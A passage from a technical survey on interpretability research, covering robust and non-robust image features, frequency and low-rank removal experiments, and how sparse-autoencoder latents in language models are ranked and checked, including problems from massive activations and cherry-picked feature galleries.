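The random-target result could also arise because the attack slightly changes robust features, which people can see. Goh (2019) measured this effect in *Robust Feature Leakage*. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. With random labels, it averages 0 among both the images labelled "cat" and those labelled "dog". If the attack pushes the feature by 0.1 towards the assigned label, the averages become 0.1 and −0.1. A new network can learn from this small difference that a high value means "cat", and then use the feature to classify ordinary photographs correctly.

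Goh trained a new linear classifier on the random-target images, using only the ten features of a robust linear classifier. It reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. Goh says robust features can explain at least 23.5 of the 88 points, and calls this a weak lower bound because nonlinear features might explain more. The 88 seems to come from the wrong column, because Ilyas and colleagues report 87.9% for Restricted ImageNet and 63.3% for CIFAR-10. Guessing gives 10% on CIFAR-10, so the leakage Goh found could account for about 13.5 of the 53.3 points above chance, or a quarter.

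On the next-class images, the same method gave 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. In that version every cat has the same wrong label, and a small change to an image can't reverse a robust feature, so a network that learned from robust features would get ordinary photographs wrong. Ilyas and colleagues replied that leakage was a valid concern and one of the main reasons they had built the next-class version.

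That version also shows which features the new network relied on more. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, it predicted the correct class 43.7% of the time and the next class, which the robust features pointed to, 16.2% of the time. When Ilyas and colleagues built the training set by attacking a robust network instead, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%.

The next-class experiment also helps address a weakness in the definition. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) objects that a mixture of features can qualify as useful and non-robust even if its fragile part is useless. For example, a mixture might add 0.6 times a robust feature that always equals the label to 0.8 times an unrelated feature that an attacker can shift by 2. Its usefulness is 0.6 and its robust usefulness is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that their definition allows this, but replied that attacking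 such a mixture would change only the useless part. The next-class network would then have learned to link the robust part with the wrong label, and would have failed on ordinary images.

The experiment shows that the existing network *uses* non-robust features, in the sense given earlier. The faint changes came from attacking that network, so it responded to them, and another network could learn real categories from them. But nobody removed these features from the existing network's input, so we don't know how much accuracy it would lose without them. Adversarial examples also don't all have to work this way. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the team says it never meant to claim that they do, and welcomes a counterexample by Preetum Nakkiran, whose adversarial images taught new classifiers nothing useful.

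### Removing the detail from the test images

Jere and colleagues ran the removal test on a frozen, naturally trained ResNet-50. They gave the network every rank-*k* version of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Accuracy rose sharply between rank 50 and rank 100 and then levelled off. The researchers judged that the terms between these ranks add no meaningful content to the picture, and concluded that the network uses features that people often can't see.

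The rise in accuracy is good evidence that removing these terms harms the network. The claim about people is weaker because it relies on the researchers' own judgement of sample images, and they report no test with human viewers. An image can also become visibly sharper without gaining any new content. The researchers label their result as test accuracy, but the procedure they describe counts an answer as correct if it matches the network's answer on the full image. If they used that procedure, the curve shows when the network's answers, right or wrong, stop changing.

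Truncation could also cause errors by making the images look abnormal. Low-rank images are often blurry, and omitting terms can leave streaks across the picture because each term is a column pattern times a row pattern. The network was never trained on such images, so its errors could come from either the missing information or the strange appearance. Li and Janson call these two kinds of harm deletion and spoofing.

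Jere and colleagues also tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the same images, which is the nearest thing to a control. It was less accurate than the ordinary network on full images but more than 20 points better at some low ranks, and its accuracy didn't depend on ranks 50 to 100 in the same way. The low-rank images therefore still held enough information for a classifier to do much better than the ordinary network did, so lost information can't explain that network's whole drop in accuracy. But the comparison doesn't show whether the ordinary network did worse because it relied on the removed detail or because the truncation itself disrupted it, since adversarial training could help with both.

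One test would be to replace the weak terms with those of another photograph instead of deleting them. The image would then have a normal amount of fine detail, but the detail would be unrelated to the object. If accuracy recovered, the original drop came mostly from the image's abnormal appearance. A continued drop would be harder to interpret, because detail from another photograph can also cause errors.

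### Removing the detail from the training images

In *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) used the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, to remove faint detail from images before training networks on them. They deleted each image's weakest waves in one version and its highest frequencies in another, then tested the networks on unaltered images. Across seven datasets, including handwritten digits, CIFAR-100 and a small subset of ImageNet, accuracy hardly changed even when they deleted more than half of the waves.

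Jere and colleagues also trained on low-rank images and tested on full ones. Their results agree for CIFAR-10 but not for the full ImageNet.

| CIFAR-10 training images | Accuracy | ImageNet training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (rank 32) | 95.2% | Full (rank 224) | 78.4% |
| Rank 20 | 95.4% | Rank 100 | 74.0% |
| Rank 10 | 94.9% | Rank 50 | 70.2% |
| Rank 5 | 91.5% | Rank 30 | 69.1% |

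On ImageNet, training on rank-100 images lowered accuracy by more than 4 points, even though Jere and colleagues describe these images as visually identical to the originals. They conclude that ImageNet contains many imperceptible features that contribute to accuracy. This is plausible, since telling apart 1,000 categories may take finer detail than telling apart ten. But the test images also contained detail that was missing from the training images, and this mismatch may have caused some of the loss. Testing the same networks on low-rank images would separate the two effects.

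The result also depends on what gets removed. Ilyas and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 training set meant to keep only the features that a robust network uses. To replace each original photograph, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until it produced roughly the same activations as the photograph in the robust network's second-to-last layer. An ordinary network trained on this set reached 85.4% accuracy on normal test images, about 10 points below the usual score. Non-robust features therefore seem harder to replace than weak SVD terms, although the artificial images may also have made learning harder.

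### How all three results can be true

Faint detail can be useful, necessary to one trained network, and replaceable in the next. Suppose half of a set of images show zebras. A coarse outline *c* is 1 for zebras and 0 for everything else, while a faint detail *d* is 0.1 for zebras and 0 for everything else, so *d* has 1% of the energy of *c*. A trained network computes

0.5·c + 5·d

and answers "zebra" when the result is above 0.75. Zebras give 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so it is always right.

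A new network trained on *d* alone can also classify every image correctly, because multiplying *d* by 10 recovers the label. If we instead set *d* to 0 in the first network's test images, its output for zebras is only 0.5, and it misses every one. A network trained without *d* can still classify every image correctly using *c* alone. The frozen network fails because its weights require both signals, as in the earlier AND network, even though either signal is enough for the task.

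The real experiments used different datasets and different ways of removing detail, and the strongest claim that faint detail can be replaced comes from the smaller datasets. For ImageNet, the evidence supports a narrower conclusion. Faint detail is useful, an ordinary ResNet-50 does badly when some of it is missing, and retraining without that detail recovers most but not all of the accuracy.

### Sensitivity to detail that the network doesn't need

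A network can also be sensitive to faint detail without depending on it. In the zebra example, training with *d* fixed at 0 gives no reason to change the network's weight on *d*. Suppose that weight starts at 2 and stays there, so the network computes c + 2·d and answers "zebra" when the result is above 0.5. An ordinary zebra gives 1.2. If noise lowers *d* by 0.5, the output falls to 0.2 and the network no longer answers "zebra", although it learned nothing from *d*.

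Ma and colleagues make this argument for linear models. If some frequencies have no energy in the training data, their weights don't affect the ordinary loss, so many different solutions are perfect. But among those solutions, the loss under the worst change of length ε is

ε²·‖w‖²/2,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the whole list of weights. Needless weight on an empty frequency costs nothing until someone disturbs that frequency.

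In experiments on real networks, noise was added to one of ten frequency bands at a time. Noise in the lowest band did similar damage however the networks had been trained. On CIFAR-100, noise in the middle and upper bands badly hurt networks trained with Adam or RMSProp, two popular methods, but had much less effect on those trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. All these networks had similar accuracy on clean images, so a network's sensitivity to noise in a frequency band is a poor guide to how much accuracy it gains from that band.

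Measurements of sensitivity can also seem to conflict. Yin and colleagues added single waves of fixed strength to images and found that naturally trained networks were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) measured the smallest change within a frequency band that changes the network's answer. For ImageNet networks, that change had to be much larger at high frequencies than at low ones. But the ImageNet map from Yin and colleagues covers only the 63 × 63 lowest frequencies of a 224 × 224 image, a little over a quarter of the way to the finest detail along each axis. Both results could hold if these networks are sensitive to low and middle frequencies and fairly insensitive to the highest.

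This pattern comes at least partly from the data. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the high and low frequencies in the training images, the retrained networks' sensitivity largely swapped too.

### Vision models in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies cover more kinds of model, but many don't test dependence. Kitessa and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, looked for frequency information in CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. They divided the frequencies into 12 bands and trained linear probes to predict each band's share of the image's energy. The probes worked best on activations from the middle layers and less well near the output. This shows that the activations carry information about *how much* fine detail an image has, but not that they carry the pattern of that detail or that the models use either.

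Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, searched for small sets of frequencies that are enough for a model to recognise a class. An earlier method, from *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023), removed one frequency at a time and ranked each by how much the loss rose. This can miss frequencies that matter only together. The newer method tests random combinations that each keep 60% of the spectrum's patches, picks those with the lowest loss for a class, and repeats the process within them using smaller patches. After six rounds, 0.6⁶, or about 5%, of the frequencies remain.

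For some ImageNet classes, both convolutional networks and transformers could still recognise many images from that 5% of frequencies. The selected frequencies are therefore sufficient for those classes, but the networks may not need them, since another 5% might work as well. The selected frequencies can also be visible to people, because the search can select low frequencies, and many of the sets correspond to visible textures.

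*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. At test time, it filtered each image more and more severely and recorded when the answer changed. Removing either high or low frequencies changed answers, and the models' preference for their original answer usually shrank gradually before the change. This is evidence that these models depend on both ends of the spectrum, with the same caveat about abnormal images. It doesn't show that they depend on detail people cannot see, because a severe low-pass filter also removes visible edges.

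*Plug, Play, and Fortify* (2026) has the same problem. It reports that in fine-grained classification, where the categories look alike, removing high frequencies hurt a ResNet18 more than removing low ones. It attributes the damage to larger filters that erode details such as edges, and says that the smallest filters remove only imperceptible noise.

Transformers have also shown sensitivity to finer frequencies. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) found that the gap in accuracy between natural and adversarial images grew as higher frequencies were added back, in both convolutional networks and vision transformers. For convolutional networks, filtering out the middle and high frequencies of adversarial images reduced the attack's effect.

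To test whether a current classifier depends on detail that people cannot see, an experimenter could first ask people to tell full images from low-rank versions, and find the lowest rank at which they do no better than chance. The experimenter would then test the frozen classifier on the same images at that rank. If its accuracy falls, training and testing a copy at that rank would show how much of the lost accuracy can be recovered from the remaining detail. Replacing the weak terms removed from each image with those of other photographs would help to show whether the truncation itself disrupted the original classifier.

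## Ranking learned features inside language models

A sparse autoencoder can split one layer of a language model into tens of thousands of latents (called "features" in this section), so researchers usually rank them and study the top few. Four kinds of ranking are common.

| Ranking | Score for each latent | What it takes to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | How often or how strongly it fires | Recorded activations |
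| Correlation | How closely its activation follows a behaviour | Recorded activations and outputs |
| Attribution | Activation times the output's slope, averaged over prompts | One forward and one backward pass per prompt |
| Ablation | Damage when the latent is set to zero or another value | One extra run per latent and prompt |

Ranking 16,384 latents by ablation on 200 prompts could take 3.3 million runs, although the experimenter can skip prompts on which a latent is inactive. Attribution takes 200 forward and 200 backward passes.

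### Why recorded activations aren't enough

Suppose two units, h1 and h2, are equal on every prompt. The output could be h1, h2, or 4·h2 − 3·h1. All three formulas give the same output on every prompt, so they give the same correlations. But adding 1 to h1 alone changes the output by 1, 0 or −3, depending on the formula, so the recorded activations don't determine the size or sign of the effect.

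Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that if an intervention moves the activations in a direction along which they never varied across the prompts, many different models fit the observations equally well but disagree about the intervention's effect. In their own tests, nearly all of a typical intervention lay in such directions. They compared prompts with the same task, answer and length, which left at most eleven prompts in a group. The activations of eleven prompts can differ along at most ten directions, in a space with many thousands of dimensions.

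Someone who has the model's weights can compute the missing slopes. Guo and colleagues define the attribution of an intervention as

α = E[ Δ(H) · ∇F(H) ],

where *H* is the activation, Δ(H) is the change that the intervention makes to it, *F* is the output, ∇F is its gradient, and E is the average over prompts. Setting latent *j* to zero subtracts its activation times its direction at every position, so

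α_j = −E[ Σ_t z_j(t) · s_j(t) ],

where z_j(t) is the latent's activation at position *t* and s_j(t) is the output's slope along the latent's direction there. This is gradient times activation with the sign reversed.

Multiplying activation by slope on each prompt and then averaging can give a different result from multiplying the two averages. Suppose a latent has an activation of 10 on a tenth of the prompts and 0 on the rest, and the slope is 1 when the latent is active and 0 otherwise. Ablating it lowers the output by 1 on average, but multiplying the average activation (1) by the average slope (0.1) predicts a drop of only 0.1. In tests by Guo and colleagues, the part that this shortcut misses was larger than the part it captures for 17% to 52% of latents, depending on the model.

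### Attribution and probes against ablation

Guo and colleagues compared two ways of predicting an ablation's effect with the measured effect in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with one sparse autoencoder. The tasks included naming a country's capital and adding numbers. To measure the effect, they set one latent at a time to zero and recorded the change in the log-probability of the answer. One prediction used the gradient on the same prompt. The other used a linear probe that estimated the log-probability from the latent's activation at the last position.

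When an ablation had any effect, the gradient predicted its sign in 91% to 97% of cases and the probe in 17% to 35%. The probe scored below the 50% or so expected from guessing because many latents fire only at earlier positions, where the probe can't detect them. It then predicts no change, which counts as a miss. Probes fitted to the average over all positions mostly avoided this problem, but their predictions still differed in sign from the attribution in 16% to 54% of cases.

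Gradients predicted the size of the effect less consistently. Their correlation with the real effect was 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama, but only 0.60 and 0.57 in the two Gemma models.

The rankings can differ widely. Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A correlation-type method called FDFI, which allows for latents that vary together, selected 39 latents for this task. Ablating its top-ranked latent raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating its 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, although that ablation changed the activations only a quarter as much. The gradient closely predicted both results.

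Removing the 23rd latent changed the model's output, but it raised the probability of the right answer. A large effect in either direction produces a high attribution score, so a researcher who wants to know what the model depends on must keep the sign. The example is more an illustration than evidence, because Guo and colleagues chose it by a rule that required attribution to do better than FDFI, and only one task qualified.

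Their stronger evidence comes from prompts they hadn't used to select latents. They picked up to ten latents per task by each method, ablated them together, and measured the average change in the answer's log-probability, ignoring its sign. The sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation or by probe weight in all 28 combinations of model and task. They had larger effects than the FDFI sets in 23 combinations, but smaller effects on average in Gemma-2-2B, and the overall advantage over FDFI was within the margin of error. The test also favours attribution, because the latents chosen by that method all had predicted effects in the same direction, while those chosen by the other methods could cancel each other out.

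Attribution is also reliable only for fairly small changes. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues pushed the activations along each latent's direction. When the push was small, attribution correctly identified which of the latents selected by FDFI had the largest effect in all 28 combinations. When the push was five times the latent's highest activation, it did so in only 5, compared with about 3 expected from guessing.

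### Rarely firing latents

Ranking latents by how often they fire takes the least computation. Sarkar and Deka (2026) tested whether firing rate indicates influence by comparing firing rates with a causal score in 20 sparse autoencoders of four types. This was a secondary part of their paper, *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, which mainly aimed to estimate how many independent directions in a layer affect a model's output.

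In three types of sparse autoencoder (standard ReLU, gated and p-anneal), latents that fired rarely were more likely to count as causal, with rank correlations between −0.70 and −0.10. In the fourth type, TopK, latents that fired often were more likely to count as causal, with a correlation of +0.74.

The difference may come from how TopK autoencoders choose which latents fire. At each position, a TopK autoencoder keeps only the *k* latents with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. A latent has to beat others to fire at all, so one that fires often also tends to have large activations. Sarkar and Deka argue that this raises its causal score, which includes the size of the activation:

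causal score = E[ |activation × gradient of the loss| ].

In the other types, a latent doesn't have to compete for a limited number of slots, so it can fire often but weakly. It is less clear why rare latents do well there. The score averages over all the text, including text where the latent doesn't fire, so a rare latent needs a large effect when it fires to score well.

As the formula shows, the "causal" score is itself an attribution. On 1,000 latents, its rank correlation was 0.84 with the effect of replacing activations with those from another run, 0.36 with the effect of zero ablation, and 0.19 with the effect of mean ablation. The last was indistinguishable from zero. The study therefore shows which latents get high gradient-based scores, but it does not show that models depend more on rare latents. The weak agreement with zero ablation contrasts with Guo and colleagues' results.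 The two studies used different text and different measures of the output, and Sarkar and Deka took absolute values, which discard the sign that gradients predicted well.

### When the most damaging latents don't recur

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a serious problem at the top of ablation rankings, which would seem to be the safest kind because they measure damage directly. They trained several TopK autoencoders on the same activations from the middle of a model, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. A latent *recurred* if another run had a latent whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own.

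In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 latents that did the most damage when ablated did not recur in another run, compared with about 27 expected for 50 latents picked at random. The table gives the share that did recur for six of the ten models. PC1 is the first principal component of the activations, and the last two columns show the effect of two remedies described below.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | All latents | Top 50 | Top 50, PC1-aligned latents excluded | Top 50, trained without PC1 |
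|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 48% | 6% | 95% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 47% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 66% | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 63% | 6% | 90% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 58% | 87% | 96% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 58% | 92% | 92% | 94.5% |

Removing a single latent could raise GPT-2's perplexity by 17%. But if another training run would have produced different top-ranked latents, the ranking is weak evidence of which features GPT-2 itself depends on.

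### Massive activations and cancelling latents

Delisle and Tan trace the problem to massive activations. In many language models, a few units take enormous values at a few positions, often at the first token. These values make the tokens "attention sinks", which draw attention from later positions largely regardless of the text's content. The values are so large that PC1 alone accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models tested.

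An autoencoder has to reconstruct the huge component along PC1. A single latent pointing along PC1 could do this, but so could several that each point partly along it, as long as their contributions in other directions cancel. TopK limits how many latents fire but not how large their activations are, so it doesn't inherently favor the single latent. Different training runs may therefore split PC1 differently.

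Suppose the activation is (5.6, 0), where the first number lies along PC1. Two latents with directions (0.28, 0.96) and (0.28, −0.96) can reconstruct it exactly if each has an activation of 10:

10·(0.28, 0.96) + 10·(0.28, −0.96) = (2.8, 9.6) + (2.8, −9.6) = (5.6, 0).

Removing both latents leaves (0, 0), a squared error of 5.6², or about 31. Removing only the second leaves (2.8, 9.6), a squared error of 2.8² + 9.6² = 100. So removing one latent produces about three times the error of removing both. Most of the larger error comes from the 9.6, which was never in the model's activation. In Li and Janson's terms, the ablation has spoofed the model instead of only deleting information. Keeping the reconstruction error wouldn't prevent this, because setting the latent to zero subtracts the same vector either way.

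The trained autoencoders fit this account. In each model, between 38 and 106 latents, about 1% of those in use, pointed partly along PC1. At most 2.6% of these recurred, whereas the few latents that pointed mostly along PC1 recurred in every run.

Delisle and Tan then removed only the part of each top-50 latent at right angles to PC1, which left the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In four of the affected models, this did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole latent. That rules out the loss of PC1 as the main cause, but the removed parts could still have carried useful information. Delisle and Tan also measured cancellation directly by dividing the sum of the right-angle parts' squared lengths by the squared length of their sum. This ratio is about 1 when the parts don't cancel. It ranged from 1.9 in Gemma-2-9B to 457 in Qwen for groups of PC1-aligned latents, and from 0.89 to 0.99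 for random groups.

Switching from ablation to attribution doesn't make the rankings consistent. When Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's latents by gradient times activation, an attribution measure, only 12.5% of the top 50 recurred. In Gemma-2-9B, 16% of the top 50 by gradient times activation recurred, compared with 92% of the top 50 by ablation.

Changing the replacement value helped in some models. When each positive activation was replaced with another positive activation of the same latent and zeros were left alone, 83% of the top 50 latents recurred in GPT-2, but only 27.5% did in Pythia-1.4B.

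### A reconstruction score that hides the error

Massive activations also distort variance explained, the usual measure of how well an autoencoder reconstructs a layer. The autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. The two figures are consistent because PC1 holds 99.888% of the variance, and the autoencoders reconstruct it almost perfectly. The unexplained third of the remaining 0.112% is only about 0.04% of the total.

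When the error along PC1 is negligible, the relation is

unexplained share outside PC1 ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − PC1's share of the variance).

For Qwen, the hidden error is about 890 times the reported error. Variance is a poor measure of how much of the Qwen layer the autoencoder has captured, just as it was a poor measure of which features the controlled networks used.

### Taking PC1 out of the ranking

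The main remedy is to remove PC1 from the activations before training the autoencoder, then add it back to the reconstruction. This raised the recurrence of the top 50 latents from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the models where they had recurred less often than other latents. It also reduced the unexplained variance outside PC1 by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8–4.9% in the other models.

A researcher using an existing autoencoder can leave PC1-aligned latents out of the ranking. Delisle and Tan excluded latents whose squared cosine similarity to PC1 was at least 0.01. (A random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions averages 0.0013.) This excluded less than 4% of latents in every model and worked about as well as retraining. In GPT-2, the average damage from ablating one of the top 50 latents fell from 0.097 to 0.013 nats, so the excluded latents accounted for most of the original average.

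In three of the four models, the filtered ranking also found latents that were more useful for changing behaviour. Delisle and Tan chose five latents from the top 50 and copied their activations from a sentence with a singular subject to one with a plural subject, or the reverse. An edit counted as a success if the model switched between "is" and "are" and a similar edit involving a noun that wasn't the subject made no difference. Filtering the ranking raised the success rate from 0% to 9% in GPT-2, 32% in Pythia-1.4B and 4% in Qwen. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate was about 65% with either ranking.

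A model may still depend on PC1 when a ranking leaves it out. When Delisle and Tan replaced PC1 with its overall average in the models themselves, the loss rose from 3.93 to 4.73 nats in GPT-2 and from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen. When they instead used its average at each position, GPT-2's loss stayed at 3.93 and Qwen's rose only to 4.44. GPT-2 therefore depends on PC1 having roughly the right value at each position, but hardly depends on its variation with the text. A report that filters out PC1-aligned latents should include a separate test of PC1.

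### Which models and autoencoders escaped

The top-50 latents in the two Gemma models recurred more often than other latents from the start. PC1 accounts for less of the variance in those models, though still 69% and 78%. In Pythia-1.4B, the problem disappeared at the final layer, where PC1 accounts for 11%.

ReLU autoencoders trained with a penalty on the sum of their activations also avoided this problem, with 95% to 100% of the top 50 latents recurring in every model tested. In the example above, a single latent along PC1 would need an activation of 5.6, while the two cancelling latents need a total of 20, so the penalty favours the single latent. Adding a similar penalty to GPT-2's TopK autoencoder raised recurrence from 6.4% to 94.9% and barely changed reconstruction.

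Even with the penalty, latents that pointed partly along PC1 made up 73% of the top 50. Many more of them now recurred, but recurrence shows only that the result doesn't depend on one particular training run, not that a latent stands for something the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and compared latents that recurred in at least 95% of the other runs with those that recurred in at most 5%. Removing random samples of the stable latents damaged the model's predictions more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for their lower firing rate. This result can be consistent with Delisle and Tan's, because a random sample contains few of the highest-ranked latents. Across all latents, Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive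 correlation between damage and recurrence, of 0.11 to 0.19.

A latent that doesn't recur across runs isn't necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents in different runs span similar subspaces, so each run may divide the same region of the activations along different axes. In that case, removing the whole subspace would be a better test than removing one latent.

The amount of training data also affects recurrence. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the latents of autoencoders trained on smaller amounts of Gemma-2-2B data with those of one trained on 500 million tokens. Under a strict matching rule, 2% of latents matched after training on 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Delisle and Tan used 5 million tokens, so more data might have raised their recurrence rates overall. But a shortage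 of data doesn't explain why the most damaging latents recurred so much less than the rest, or why removing PC1 fixed this with the same data.

### Later latents that switch on and off

Some researchers rank a latent by its effect on latents in the next layer instead of on the model's output. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) shows why this is risky with TopK autoencoders. In five pairs of public autoencoders at neighbouring layers, setting one latent to zero changed which latents the next autoencoder selected in 74% to 89% of cases.

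The sharp cutoff causes this. Suppose an autoencoder keeps only the two latents with the highest scores, and three latents have scores of 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. Their activations are 5.0, 3.0 and 0. If an ablation in the previous layer lowers the second score to 2.8, the third latent replaces the second, and the activations become 5.0, 0 and 2.9. A change of 0.2 in one score has changed two activations by about 3 each.

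Ordinary attribution keeps the original selection, so it would predict that the second activation falls by 0.2 and the third stays at 0. Li instead added the predicted change to every score and applied the top-*k* rule again. In Pythia-70M, this lowered the median error in the predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. For a pair of ReLU autoencoders, the errors were already small, at 0.075 before the correction and 0.022 after, because a ReLU latent that switches on rises from zero instead of jumping.

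The corrected predictions of the latents were more accurate than the ordinary ones but predicted the model's output less well. Li wrote the predicted latents back into Pythia-70M and measured its preference for the correct verb form. The average error was 0.285 logits with the corrected predictions, 0.146 with the ordinary ones, and 0.237 when predicting no change. When latents switch on and off, the reconstruction changes more than the model's activation does, and a change in the reconstruction error makes up the difference. Li's edit held that error fixed, so it left out this compensating change.

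Much of the switching therefore comes from the autoencoder's cutoff, not from the model. If a later latent turns on after an ablation, the change may look like self-repair even though the model's activation has barely changed. A test for self-repair should measure what the later layers themselves add to the output.

### A procedure for ranking and checking latents

1. Choose the behaviour, the output score and the replacement value before looking at any latents. Divide the prompts into one set for choosing latents and another for testing them.
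2. Calculate PC1's share of the variance in the layer, and report the reconstruction error with and without PC1. If PC1 dominates, train the autoencoder without it or flag every latent that points partly along it.
3. Train at least one more autoencoder with a different random seed, on the same data.
4. Make a shortlist by attribution. Multiply activation by gradient at each position, add up the results for each prompt, and then average over prompts. Keep the sign. Add some latents that rank highly by correlation or activation, because a gradient can be zero even when removing the latent would matter.
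5. Ablate each shortlisted latent on the test prompts and measure the effect on the model's output. Keep the reconstruction error in place. Repeat with a second replacement value, and compare the results with those for random latents that fire about as often.
6. Rank the flagged latents separately. Remove them as a group and, in another test, replace PC1 with its average at each position. If removing one flagged latent does more damage than removing the group, suspect cancellation.
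7. Check how many of the top latents recur in the other autoencoder, and compare this with the rate for all latents. If a latent doesn't recur, look for a group that spans the same subspace in both runs, and ablate that subspace.
8. Remove the surviving latents together, since some may stand in for one another or cancel.

The experimenter should report each latent's attribution, the effect of ablating it under each replacement value, and whether it recurs across runs. Suppose setting latent A to zero raises the loss by 0.10 nats, but setting it to its mean raises the loss by only 0.01. A also points partly along PC1 and doesn't recur. Setting latent B to either value raises the loss by 0.02 nats, and B has almost no overlap with PC1 and recurs in every run. Zero ablation alone would rank A first, but the evidence that the model depends on a particular feature is stronger for B.

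## Judging whether the features shown represent the network

A published explanation of a network usually shows a few dozen features out of many thousands. A feature here is any piece of the network's activity that someone picks out to show, such as a unit, a direction or a latent. Saying that the features shown represent the network could mean any of three things.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
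|---|---|
| The features shown are a fair sample of all the features | A selection rule, set in advance, that doesn't favour striking features, and examples from each feature's whole range of activation |
| They account for a stated share of the network's behaviour | Ablation of the displayed features and, separately, of everything else |
| They still account for that share on other inputs | The same ablations on inputs that nobody used to choose the features |

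A set of displayed features can pass one of these tests and fail the others. Twenty latents drawn at random are a fair sample, but they may contribute almost nothing to the answer on a given prompt. The ten latents with the highest attribution may produce most of that answer, but they don't show how readable a typical latent is, and a different ten may matter on another prompt.

### Choosing which features to show

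Suppose 10% of a dictionary's 10,000 latents respond to something a person can name. Someone who browses until they find 20 of these can publish a gallery in which every latent has a clear meaning. A random sample of 50 latents would include only about five with a clear meaning. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) guards against this by showing 50 randomly sampled features from various layers of each language model it studies, as well as the features that matter in its case studies.

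If the rule isn't a random draw, it matters when the researcher chose it. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied explanations that tell people what would have changed a model's decision. They call an explanation cherry-picked if it doesn't rank first under the rule that is supposed to select it. In one invented example, a model refuses a woman a loan, and the explanation with the fewest changes would alter her income and her gender. A lender who wants to hide the role of gender can look at all the explanations, then announce a different rule, such as the smallest overall distance. Under that rule, an explanation that doesn't change gender narrowly wins, with a distance of 1.025 against 1.044.

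Both rules are standard, so an auditor who sees only the second has no reason to object. In experiments by Hinns and colleagues, cherry-picking often changed the usual quality scores less than ordinary variation between valid explanations did. A researcher who can rank features by activation, variance, attribution or ablation has the same freedom to choose a rule after seeing the results, although the experiments didn't study features inside networks.

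### Top examples and optimised images

The examples shown for each feature are also selected. Researchers often label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this for single neurons in BERT's final layer, using four collections of text. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and described an event, and those from novels described people taking out objects such as a business card.

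Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets and in 14% of the random sets. But each neuron averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Directions chosen at random produced patterns about as often as neurons did (82%), so a clear pattern in the top ten doesn't show that a neuron has a special role.

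This happens partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. Almost any direction therefore has a cluster of similar sentences at its far end, and the cluster differs between collections. Outliers also took up much of the lists, with the 1% of Quora sentences farthest from the others filling 48% of all the top-ten places.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also examined the neurons' whole range of activation. They split each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within any one collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, against 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed one in all four collections. That is still far more than chance would produce in all four, so some neurons do follow something general, but most trends didn't hold across all four.

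Optimised images produce an even more extreme response. To make one, a researcher starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to raise a unit's activation, usually far above what any photograph produces. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network processes these images the way it processes photographs. They made an image for each class's output unit in GoogLeNet and compared the activations in earlier layers with those for photographs. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0.

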